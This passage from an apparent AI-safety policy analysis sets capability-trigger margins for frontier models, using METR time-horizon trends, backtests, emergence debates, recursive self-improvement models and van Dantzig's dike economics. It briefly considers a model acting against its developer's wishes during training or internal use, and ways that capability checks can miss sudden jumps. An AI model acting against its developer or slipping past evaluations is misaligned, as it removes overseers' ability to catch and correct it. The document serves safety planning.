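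People who follow AI closely also underestimated how much it would speed up research. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to two. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for predicting rapid progress, had put the chance of the acceleration that occurred at about 4 percent. His colleague Eli Lifland then moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. A developer that had based its safety margin on such a forecast would have had to revise it quickly.

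Some people have expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes on the tasks METR used at the time, 1.8 doublings less. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, models by late 2026 complete software tasks that take people months. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-6 Astra at that point was about a week.

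Expert opinion is more useful for widening a forecast's range than for replacing its central estimate. If several well-informed people think the pace of progress could double, a developer should work out how that would affect its safety margin, even if the trend shows no sign of it.

### Testing the rule on past data

Backtesting means applying a rule to the past and counting how often it would have failed. For the growth term, it works like this:

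1. Pick a past date and set aside everything published after it.
2. Apply the rule to the remaining data to get a growth term.
3. Find the best model at the end of the lead time, and record a breach if growth exceeded the term.
4. Repeat from other dates, and compare the share of breaches with the share the developer is willing to accept.

Greenblatt's post allows one such test because it records what a careful observer could have known in August 2025. He put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Over eight months, those rates give 1.8, 1.3 and 1.2 doublings. GPT-5, released that August, had a time horizon of 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks. Early the next year, METR estimated Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, which is at least 2.2 doublings above GPT-5's. All three growth terms would have been too small.

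The next table is a simpler comparison that uses fixed growth terms of 1.1 and 2 doublings. All the horizons except Mythos Preview's come from METR's January 2026 list.

| Starting model | Best listed model within about eight months | Growth in doublings | Is 1.1 enough? | Is 2 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 minutes) | GPT-4, November 2023 version (3.6 minutes) | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
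| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (60 minutes) | GPT-5 (214 minutes) | 1.8 | No | Yes |
| o3, April 2025 (121 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 1.4 | No | Yes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (214 minutes) | Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours) | At least 2.2 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (320 minutes) | Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours) | At least 1.6 | No | Unclear |

A growth term of 1.1 fails in four of the five cases, which is strong evidence against using it as the only estimate. A term of two doublings fails in at least one. Other parts of the margin might have covered the extra growth and prevented overshoot in that case, but a developer can't count on some of the allowance for test error being left over.

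This test is rough because the periods overlap, the list omits some models, and METR corrected an error in its method between the January list and the Mythos Preview estimate. The test also uses revised figures that nobody had at the time. On METR's older tasks, growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 was only 1.3 doublings, so a developer checking its rule in October 2025 would have seen a much smaller breach.

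A backtest is better at exposing a bad rule than at proving a good one. By the same arithmetic as for failed test tasks, a rule that survived five independent periods without a breach could still have a true failure rate as high as 45 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a rule fails less than 5 percent of the time, a developer would need 59 periods without a breach, or 39 years at eight months each.

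### The running example's growth term

The fictional developer's central growth term is two doublings, or one every four months. The recent METR estimates and the capability index give similar values, between 1.9 and 2.2. The developer's slow case is 1.1 doublings, based on the original seven-month doubling time. The backtest suggests that the slow case doesn't describe recent years well, but growth could return to that pace if spending on computing power slows, as Whitfill and colleagues' projections suggest.

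| Case | Growth term | Allowance for test error | Total so far | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 2 doublings | 2.8 doublings | 4.8 doublings | 5.7 hours |
| Slow | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 hours |

Both triggers are central forecasts for their case and include no allowance for models that land above the trend line. If the developer used the slow-case trigger and progress ran at the central pace, it would start its response about three and a half months late. GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours, would be past both triggers. It would be two doublings below the unsafe level of 160 hours, so at the central pace the eight months of work would end just as models reached that level, leaving no margin for test error.

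## Allowing for sudden jumps and accelerating progress

The triggers of 5.7 and 10.7 hours assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. That assumption would fail if the time horizon jumped between two checks by much more than the trend predicts, even if growth then returned to its old pace. It would also fail if progress kept accelerating, because each doubling would take less time than the last.

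Sudden jumps and accelerating progress need different allowances. A jump of one doubling uses up one doubling of margin whether the lead time is four months or eight. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, growth rises from one doubling to two over a four-month lead time, and from two to four over an eight-month one. A shorter lead time is therefore a good defense against acceleration. It helps less with jumps, although it leaves less time for one to occur.

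### Whether warning signs come first

A safety margin works only if testers can detect some lesser ability in a model before it gains the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart call the lesser ability a precursor capability, and they doubt that it will always appear in time. The gap between the two abilities may be shorter than the developer expected, and a model could then gain both between checks. If the developer tests every two months and the true gap is one month, there is only a 50% chance that a check falls within the gap.

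The two abilities may also appear together because the same cause, such as a breakthrough in training or a better way of using existing models, produces both. More frequent checks wouldn't help in that case, because the model would never have had only the precursor.

An optimist might reply that this is an engineering problem developers can solve with more sensitive tests and a buffer. If a tester lets a model try a task 100 times instead of ten, an ability that works only 0.7 percent of the time has about an even chance of showing up. Shah and colleagues note that current models often solve a complex task at least once if they make enough attempts, so there is often a weak signal to detect.

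This works well when the gap is narrow, because a more sensitive test detects the precursor earlier and so widens the gap. It doesn't help if the abilities appear together. It also causes more false alarms and leaves the developer with a hard decision. Suppose the developer sees a 10 percent chance that its next training run will take a model past the trigger. Few companies would cancel a run for that, but over four such runs, the chance that at least one passes the trigger is 34 percent.

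A late warning matters more for some dangers than for others. For misuse by outsiders, Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough tests could still catch a sudden new ability after training and before release, if nobody has stolen the weights. For a model that acts against its developer's wishes, training and internal use may already be dangerous, so a test of the finished model can come too late. A developer worried about such a model has more reason to allow for jumps.

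### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah and colleagues base their safety plans on the assumption that big surprises will be rare. They expect general capabilities to grow fairly smoothly with the inputs to AI development, which are computing power, data and research effort, but they don't claim that growth will be smooth over calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one year, capabilities could leap in that year and still follow the trend in research effort. A developer that measures its safety margin in months therefore gets little protection from this smoothness unless it also tracks research effort.

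The argument for continuity is that thousands of people work on AI, and their work divides into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough in one leaves overall progress limited by those still unsolved. If the problems are alternatives, overall progress is the sum of many separate contributions, and an unusual gain in one adds little to it.

Studies of broad benchmarks offer some support. Shah and colleagues cite one that predicted overall scores to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in training compute. Another predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute. The second result is impressive, but with a 20-point error, a model forecast to score 40 percent could score 60, which could easily take it past a trigger.

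Shah and colleagues can accept some jumps, as long as a model does not go from complete inability to reliable success in one step, surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each one affects only a narrow skill. They argue that a narrow jump is less dangerous because the model will probably lack other skills that a real attack needs. That is less reassuring when a model already has all the other skills, since a jump in the missing one would give it everything the attack needs.

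They also conclude that less predictable progress requires a wider margin, as in this example. If capabilities were completely unpredictable, adequate protection would cost more than any developer could afford.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, the main evidence against continuous progress was "emergence". Wei and colleagues used the term in 2022 for abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the small models' scores.

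In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of these leaps came from the scoring method. Most of the cases they examined in a large collection of tasks used multiple-choice questions or required an exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, so it gets the whole answer right only 11 percent of the time. If its accuracy on each symbol rises to 95 percent, its score rises to 60 percent. A gradual improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a leap on a graph of the scores.

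Later work strengthened this explanation. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues showed that they could predict several abilities that Wei's group had called emergent. They also pointed out that smooth progress can look like a sudden jump when researchers test only a few models of very different sizes. When Shah and colleagues searched the literature, they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent accuracy. They describe two examples, one on arithmetic word problems and one on a task chosen to confuse language models. Both involved about ten times as much training compute or more, an increase that developers rarely make in one step.

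However, the score that shows a leap is often the one that matters for safety, because an attacker needs the whole attack to work. Shah and colleagues concede this, and add that researchers may discover the smoother measure only after they have seen the leap. Some tasks, such as writing a working program, have no obvious smooth measure. A developer can use partial scores for earlier warning, but it still has to find out how they relate to complete success.

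A more recent example is AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps. The best model went from completing an average of 16 steps to finishing the entire attack in three of ten attempts. This change is easy to overstate because the first figure counts steps and the second counts complete attacks. If failing any step ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will finish about 3 percent of attempts, while one that succeeds 96 percent of the time will finish about 27 percent. A modest gain in per-step reliability could therefore produce most of the change.

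For the network's owner, the difference is still whether an intrusion stalls or succeeds. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate well, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

### How large a jump to allow for

AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for abrupt progress. According to Shah and colleagues, it found several jumps that each equaled, on at least one measure, more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Because the search was extensive, the group concluded that such jumps are fairly rare and that AI is probably not an exception.

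This evidence is only partly relevant to a safety margin. A developer with an eight-month lead time could be in trouble after a jump worth six months of progress, and the rarity of century-sized jumps doesn't show that six-month ones are rare.

Recent AI models are a better guide. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the largest steps from one record-holding model to the next were about six points, and two of them came in late 2024. Each step equaled nearly five months of progress at the trend rate of about 15 points a year. Naam converts five points to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, which makes a six-point step equal to 1.2 doublings.

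The trend already predicted part of each step. If three months had passed since the previous record, the trend would account for nearly four of the six points, and about 0.45 doublings would be beyond the trend. But a developer can't choose when a step arrives. If models follow the trend for the whole lead time and a six-point step comes in the last week, almost all of its 1.2 doublings are beyond the trend. The fictional developer allows one doubling for jumps, which is near the upper end of this range.

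That doubling also covers models that fall above the trend line for ordinary reasons. A developer that has already used the upper end of a prediction interval for its growth term should not add the full allowance for jumps. With the scatter assumed in the previous section, the upper end was about one doubling above the central forecast, so adding both would count much of the same uncertainty twice.

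One doubling may still be too small a margin for a particular danger, because a general index can hide a jump in one skill. Suppose an index is the simple average of 20 skills, and a new model scores 60 points higher on hacking but no higher on the other 19. The index rises by only three points, which would look like an ordinary release. Epoch AI combines its benchmarks by a more complicated method, but any single measure of general ability has this weakness. A developer worried about hacking should measure the steps between successive models on hacking tasks and base its margin on the largest one.

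A jump can also occur without a new model. Shah and colleagues warn that someone outside the company may find a way to get much more out of a model already on the market. If the method works through the ordinary service, many users could gain abilities that the developer never tested. The allowance for the elicitation gap covers some of this risk, but only if the improvement is no larger than the developer assumed.

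### How AI could speed up its own development

Progress could accelerate through a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI systems as additions to the research workforce, which grows as they improve.

The loop doesn't have to produce acceleration, because discoveries usually get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. If each round of improvement makes the next one smaller, progress slows down unless people add computing power or staff. Progress speeds up without these additions if each round makes the next one larger. Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration.

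Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

Strength = return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better methods on AI capability

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than one. They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast methods have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to one. They measure the effect of better methods on Epoch AI's index, and find that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

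The remaining quantity is how much one more index point adds to research productivity. If a point adds about 15 percent, then 0.065 points add 1 percent to research effort. That extra effort improves methods by another 1 percent, which is just enough to keep the loop at a constant rate. If a point added more than that 15 percent, progress would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold over the same period, the models would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive.

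The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high because it is based on staff's reports about themselves, so acceleration is less likely to be sustaining itself already. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

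The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of a tenth. If research effort still triples each year, the faster rate makes the return to research about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent per index point, below their estimate of 9 percent. If research effort has been more than tripling each year, the threshold rises again. The calculation helps show what companies should measure, but it can't rule out that the loop is already strong enough.

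### More and better AI researchers

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the number of AI researchers separately from what they can do. Earlier models, including those of Eth and Davidson and of the AI Futures Project, represent research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI researcher.

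In Tadepalli's model, AI can speed itself up only if two things improve fast enough. AI has to learn to do a growing share of research tasks, or else the tasks only people can do will hold up the rest. It also has to become more efficient, so that the same computers can run more automated researchers. Otherwise, automating more tasks spreads a fixed amount of computing power more thinly.

For both capability and efficiency, a return above one means that progress speeds up as research accumulates. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns have to be above one, so efficiency, with the lower estimate, is the likely bottleneck. Both were above one in 49 percent of simulations.

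Older estimates from other kinds of software are equally inconclusive. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, which estimated the return at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. The study's median estimates for four other fields were above one, but the data were too poor to be sure.

The 49 percent is the chance that the loop would eventually sustain itself. It has no date attached, so it is not the chance that progress will accelerate during the next eight months. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow progress even if AI did all the thinking. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. This may be the most useful finding for a developer, because a company can measure that rate in its own training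 runs. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

### Growth spurts

Acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model development than others, which would cause growth spurts. As a made-up example, suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them ten times as cheap, the total cost falls by 45 percent, so the same budget goes about 1.8 times as far. Even if that process became free, the budget would go only twice as far. Progress would then slow until the other process improved.

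A developer can't easily tell a temporary spurt from a permanent acceleration while it is happening. For an eight-month lead time, the difference may not matter much, because an eight-month spurt uses up as much margin as the first eight months of a permanent acceleration.

Spurts may also affect some dangers more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow skills whose results computers can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Skills that require slow experiments or good judgment could lag. A trigger for hacking might therefore need a fast-growth allowance before a trigger for laboratory advice does. Cunningham and colleagues caution that progress in narrow skills could spread to others, for example if an AI system optimizing a benchmark discovers a much better way for models to learn.

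Several things could prevent or delay any acceleration. Better methods may work only with more training compute, automated researchers may have to wait for experiments, and the supply of useful data may not keep up. Local opposition to data centers could also slow the growth of computing power. In forecasts METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8 percent chance.

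### What counts as a doubled rate of progress

Anthropic's trigger for a doubled pace of progress requires observed or expected progress to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automated research must also be a plausible cause, so that further acceleration seems likely.

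In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9). It would double about 6.3 times a year instead of about 3.2, so the doubling time would fall from 3.8 months to 1.9.

Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The distinction is helpful because staff surveys measure productivity, while a safety margin depends on progress. The part about automation is less helpful for setting a margin. If a doubled rate came entirely from larger computers, the developer would have just as little time as if it came from automation, although it would have less reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

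Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The later estimates for the company, 1.7 by its own account and 1.9 by METR's, are also below two, but the difference between 1.9 and 2 is unimportant for a safety margin. A developer should widen its margin as the pace rises instead of waiting for the pace to double, especially since confirming a trend takes time. If the doubling time has fallen to two months, a developer that waits six months to confirm it will use up three doublings of its margin.

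The wording "observe or expect" allows Anthropic to act before the evidence is complete. The company also says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for less demanding safeguards. Those earlier thresholds probably matter most for a developer with a long lead time.

### The most time that any margin can buy

A doubled rate still leaves a steady pace. If the pace itself keeps increasing, there may be a limit on how much time any margin can provide. Suppose the next doubling takes *T* months, and each doubling after that takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before. The total time for all future doublings is:

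*S* = *T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + *r*³*T* + …

Multiplying the whole series by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so *rS* = *S* − *T*. Rearranging gives:

*S* = *T* / (1 − *r*)

This holds whenever *r* is between zero and one. If *T* is 4 months and *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 4 months, 2 months, 1 month, two weeks and so on, for a total of 8 months. If a model passes the trigger at the start of this sequence, no margin gives the developer more than 8 months.

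Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes an early version of this argument, which Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI would then run twice as fast and could achieve the next doubling in one year. The one after that would take half a year, and so on, so all the doubling times would add up to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 years.

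For a margin of *M* doublings, the time available is *T* × (1 − *r*^*M*) / (1 − *r*). In the table, the first doubling takes four months.

| Margin | Steady pace | Each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last | 75 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 8 months | 7.6 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 4 doublings | 16 months | 13.8 months | 10.9 months | 7.5 months |
| 8 doublings | 32 months | 22.8 months | 14.4 months | Just under 8 months |
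| Most that any margin can buy | No limit | 40 months | 16 months | 8 months |

Mild acceleration increases the required margin only a little. If each doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before (*r* = 0.75), the fictional developer needs a margin of 2.4 doublings to cover its eight-month lead time, compared with two at a steady pace. The required margin rises steeply as *r* approaches 0.5, and at 0.5 no finite margin is enough.

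More generally, a margin can cover a lead time of *L* months only if *r* is greater than 1 − *T* / *L*. For a six-month lead time, *r* has to be above about 0.33. If the next doubling takes only two months and the lead time stays at eight months, *r* has to be above 0.75.

Developers can't measure *r* well enough to know which column of the table applies. If models scatter around the trend by half a doubling, as in the earlier invented example, a doubling that should have taken four months can appear to take from two to six. Two successive doublings of four months and three months could be the start of an acceleration or noise.

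The limit also applies only to time measured from the start of the doubling that takes *T* months. A much lower trigger would give more time if models passed it earlier, while progress was still slow. A developer therefore gains more time by setting a wide margin before progress accelerates than by widening it afterward.

### Why the limit is probably not reached exactly

The formula assumes that doubling times can become as short as you like. Ord argues that this is very unlikely, because each trip around the feedback loop takes time. Researchers, human or automated, must design a new system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the duration of one trip the generation time, and shows that capabilities can reach infinity by a fixed date only if this time shrinks toward zero fast enough.

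A minimum generation time can make a finite margin sufficient again. Suppose each generation brings one doubling and can't take less than a month. The doublings then take 4, 2, 1 and 1 months, so four fit in eight months. With a minimum of half a month, five fit, and with a quarter of a month, six fit. Halving the minimum adds only one doubling to the margin the developer needs.

This is much better than having no adequate margin, but it depends on each generation bringing no more than one doubling. Ord points out that the doubling time can keep falling toward zero even if the generation time is constant, because later generations may bring larger gains. For example, if four successive generations take two months each and bring one, two, four and eight doublings, capability doubles 15 times in eight months. Capability never becomes infinite, but a developer overshoots as soon as it reaches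 the unsafe level, which is finite.

Larger gains per generation also make acceleration look like a series of jumps. Ord warns that big steps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems. A developer that tests only finished models has a similar problem. It could schedule checks according to the amount of automated research it has done, since Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to follow that input.

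### The running example's fast case

In the fictional developer's fast case, the doubling time is two months, which gives four doublings over the eight-month lead time. This pace is twice that of the central case and matches Anthropic's definition of a doubled rate. The developer would also need to allow for four doublings if each took half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. In every case, the developer adds one doubling to allow for jumps.

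| Case | Doubling time | Growth term | Allowance for test error | Allowance for jumps | Total margin | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7 months | 1.1 doublings | 2.8 doublings | 1 doubling | 4.9 doublings | 5.4 hours |
| Central | 4 months | 2 | 2.8 | 1 | 5.8 | 2.9 hours |
| Fast | 2 months | 4 | 2.8 | 1 | 7.8 | 43 minutes |

Adding the allowance for jumps in full is cautious. If the developer treated jumps as independent of the 1.8 doublings of sampling error, the square-root rule would combine them into about 2.1 doublings instead of 2.8. Each total would then be about 0.7 doublings smaller, and the fast-case trigger would be about 72 minutes. But a better way of using models could cause a jump and also show that earlier tests had understated their ability, so the developer can't be sure that jumps and sampling error are independent.

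The fast-case trigger of 43 minutes is below METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even this trigger assumes the doubling time stays at two months. If the next doubling took two months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all future doublings would take four months in total, half the time the developer needs to put its safeguards in place.

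## Choosing the size of the margin

The fictional developer has a candidate trigger for each rate of progress, but it can adopt only one. To choose, it has to estimate how likely each rate is and decide how much risk of overshoot to accept. For illustration, it gives the slow case a 30 percent chance, the central case 50 percent and the fast case 20 percent. The table leaves out jumps for now.

| Case | Chance | Growth in eight months | With 2.8 doublings for test error | Trigger | Chance of faster growth |
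|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 1.1 doublings | 3.9 doublings | 10.7 hours | 70% |
| Central | 50% | 2 | 4.8 | 5.7 hours | 20% |
| Fast | 20% | 4 | 6.8 | 1.4 hours | 0% |

A margin based on average growth has a 20 percent chance of being too small, the same as the central margin. Average growth is 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.1 doublings, which puts the trigger at about 5.4 hours. In the fast case, this margin is nearly two doublings too small. Three other rules account for the fast case explicitly.

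### Capping the chance of overshoot

One rule is to pick the highest acceptable chance of overshoot, *p*, and use the smallest margin *M* that satisfies it:

Chance that growth, test error and jumps together exceed *M* ≤ *p*

The central trigger's 20 percent exceeds a cap of 5 percent, so the developer has to use the fast-case trigger of 1.4 hours. Any cap below 20 percent leads to the same trigger, because this simple forecast has no case between the central and fast ones.

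Other industries use caps of this kind. Koessler and colleagues note that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A cap is easy to state and audit, and using one doesn't require assigning a monetary value to a catastrophe.

A cap on the chance of overshoot can be arbitrary. A 5 percent cap takes no account of what compliance costs or how bad overshoot would be. The risk also accumulates, so a developer that accepts a 5 percent chance of overshoot at each of five successive triggers has a 23 percent chance of overshooting at least once, if the chances are independent. The 5 percent figure is also not comparable with the aviation figure, because overshoot makes a catastrophe possible, not certain. To compare them, a regulator would also have to estimate the chance of serious harm after an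 overshoot.

### Minimizing the expected cost

A developer can instead weigh the cost of a margin that is too small against the cost of one that is too large. Suppose each doubling of unnecessary margin costs one unit, and each doubling by which the margin falls short costs *k* units. If *p* is the chance that the margin is too small, widening it slightly saves *k* × *p* and wastes 1 − *p*. The developer should keep widening it until the two are equal:

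*k* × *p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1 / (1 + *k*)

If overshoot is 19 times as bad as acting early, the developer should accept a 5 percent chance of it, and if it is only four times as bad, a 20 percent chance. Anyone who proposes a 5 percent cap is therefore implicitly treating overshoot as about 19 times as bad as acting early.

In the example, the central margin wastes an average of 0.27 doublings and falls short by an average of 0.4, while the fast-case margin wastes 1.87 and never falls short. If each doubling of shortfall counts 19 times as much as a wasted doubling (*k* = 19), the average loss is 7.9 units for the central margin and 1.9 for the fast-case margin. If *k* is 2, the central margin has the lower loss, at 1.1 units against 1.9.

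Under this rule, the developer has to justify its caution by the consequences. But *k* is hard to estimate. If overshoot could contribute to thousands of deaths, *k* might be in the thousands, and the acceptable chance of overshoot would be below 0.1 percent. A forecast with three scenarios is far too coarse to show what margin would keep the chance that low. The formula also assumes that overshooting by two doublings is exactly twice as bad as overshooting by one, but most of the harm may come as soon as a model passes the unsafe level.

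### The height of a dike

The classic calculation of this kind comes from *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956). After the sea flooded the southwest of the Netherlands in February 1953, killing more than 1,800 people, van Dantzig worked out how high the country should build its dikes.

Dutch engineers once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But tide records from 1888 to 1937 showed no practical upper limit to the height of a flood. Each extra meter of dike made a flood much less likely but not impossible, so somebody had to decide how high to build.

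Van Dantzig added the cost of raising the dike to the expected cost of all future floods:

Total cost = fixed cost + *cX* + *p*₀*V*e^(−*aX*) / *r*

Here *X* is the height added in meters, *c* is the cost of each meter, and *p*₀ is the present yearly chance of a flood. *V* is the value of everything behind the dike, and *a* measures how quickly the chance of a flood falls with height. Dividing by the interest rate *r*, less economic growth, converts a yearly loss into a sum to set aside today. The total is lowest when one more centimeter of dike costs as much as it saves:

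*X* = (1 / *a*) × ln(*p*₀*Va* / *rc*)

Van Dantzig's most cautious values were a 0.38 percent yearly chance of flooding, 10 billion guilders of property, 42 million guilders per meter, *r* = 0.02 and *a* = 2.6. With these values, the formula adds 1.8 meters to a dike of 4.25 meters. His fuller version of the formula, which allowed for sinking land and doubled the losses to account for human lives and other things without a price, gave a total height of 6.73 meters.

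The best dike height depends on the logarithm of *V*, the value of what the dike protects, so even large changes in *V* have little effect on it. Doubling *V* adds only 27 centimeters, and multiplying it by ten adds 89. Similarly, people who disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be could still agree fairly closely on a margin, if the chance of overshoot falls quickly as the margin grows. Nobody knows whether it does, and an AI developer has only a few years of test scores to judge from, whereas Van Dantzig had 50 years of tide records for estimating *a*.

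TU Delft's *Economic Optimization* still teaches the method, but later work found a flaw in it. Van Dantzig's solution returns the dike to the same flood probability after each round of building. Eijgenraam's *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* calls this solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. As the land behind a dike becomes more valuable, a flood does more damage, so the acceptable chance of one should fall. Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* shows that under some conditions the best policy keeps the expected yearly loss within a fixed range.

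The same reasoning applies to AI developers. If more people use a company's models, or society depends more on the systems those models could attack, overshoot becomes more harmful. A developer that accepts a 5 percent chance of overshoot today should accept only 2.5 percent once the likely damage doubles.

### What acting too early costs

A developer that responds too early delays useful models, blocks harmless requests, and spends engineers' time and computing power on safeguards it does not yet need. Some of this work may be wasted, because safeguards designed for this year's model may not suit the one that eventually becomes dangerous.

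These costs depend heavily on the response. Designing a monitoring system a year early costs some salaries, while pausing training a year early could make a company lose its position in the industry. The ratio *k* is therefore much higher for design work than for a pause. With invented ratios of 99 for design work and 4 for a pause, the developer should start design work when the chance of being too late reaches 1 percent and pause when it reaches 20 percent. This is a good argument for having several triggers, with the lowest ones assigned to the responses that do the least harm if they come early.

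The developer also bears most of the cost of acting early, while other people suffer most of the harm from overshoot. Suppose overshoot is 19 times as bad for society as acting early, but the developer bears the full cost of acting early and only a tenth of the harm from overshoot. The developer's own ratio is then 1.9, so if it counts only its own losses, it should accept a 34 percent chance of overshoot. A company that honestly applied the cost rule to its own finances would therefore choose a margin much too small for everyone else, so a regulator should set *k*, or at least check it.

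Measuring errors in months instead of doublings also makes a wider margin harder to justify. An unnecessary doubling of margin lasts seven months in the slow case and four in the central case, so each one wastes an average of 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.1 months. In the fast case, an extra doubling prevents only two months of overshoot, or 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 months on average. The wider margin is therefore worthwhile only if a month of overshoot is more than about ten times as harmful as a month of acting early, compared with four times when errors are measured in doublings. With a ratio of 19, the fast-case trigger is the better choice by either measure.

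### Covering the worst credible case

Developers who distrust the weights can ignore them. They list the scenarios they consider credible and choose a margin that covers the largest:

*M* = the largest total of growth, test error and jumps in any credible scenario

Van Dantzig did something similar for the numbers he knew least well. He chose the dike height that would minimize cost if they turned out as bad as he thought realistic. This approach suits a group that agrees on which scenarios are possible but not on how likely they are.

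The rule still depends on probability, because somebody has to decide which scenarios count as credible. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, there may be no finite margin that is large enough, in which case the rule gives no usable trigger.

The effects of pessimistic assumptions also multiply. If the fictional developer assumes an unsafe level of 80 hours instead of 160, fast growth, a jump and 4.6 doublings of test error, its margin is 9.6 doublings and its trigger is about six minutes. That is roughly METR's estimate for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The trigger also falls in the easy stretch that Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, so a model could pass the trigger and soon reach 30 minutes with little real improvement. Van Dantzig thought his worst-case combination of assumptions was too pessimistic and settled on about 6 meters instead of 6.73.

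### The example with jumps included

The developer has so far ignored the possible jump of one doubling. In the central case, a jump brings total growth to three doublings, which the fast-case margin of four already covers. Only a jump on top of fast progress would exceed it. If a jump has a 20 percent chance in every case, another invented figure, the chances are:

| Doublings allowed for growth and jumps | Trigger | Chance of needing more |
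|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 hours | 36% |
| 3 | 2.9 hours | 20% |
| 4 | 1.4 hours | 4% |
| 5 | 43 minutes | 0% |

The 5 percent cap gives a trigger of 1.4 hours. The cost rule gives the same trigger if *k* is 19, and 2.9 hours if *k* is 4. The worst-case rule gives 43 minutes. The developer adopts the cap and sets its trigger at 1.4 hours.

A trigger of 1.4 hours is stricter than a 5 percent cap requires, because the table is based on the tests understating the model's capability by the full 2.8 doublings. If the elicitation gap is one doubling, and the sampling error follows a bell curve with a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding 1.8 doublings, the total chance of overshoot at 1.4 hours is only about 1 percent. A trigger of about 2.7 hours would bring it to 5 percent. A developer that had measured its elicitation gap could justify the higher trigger. The fictional developer has only assumed its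 gap, so it keeps the trigger at 1.4 hours.

### When each trigger would have fired

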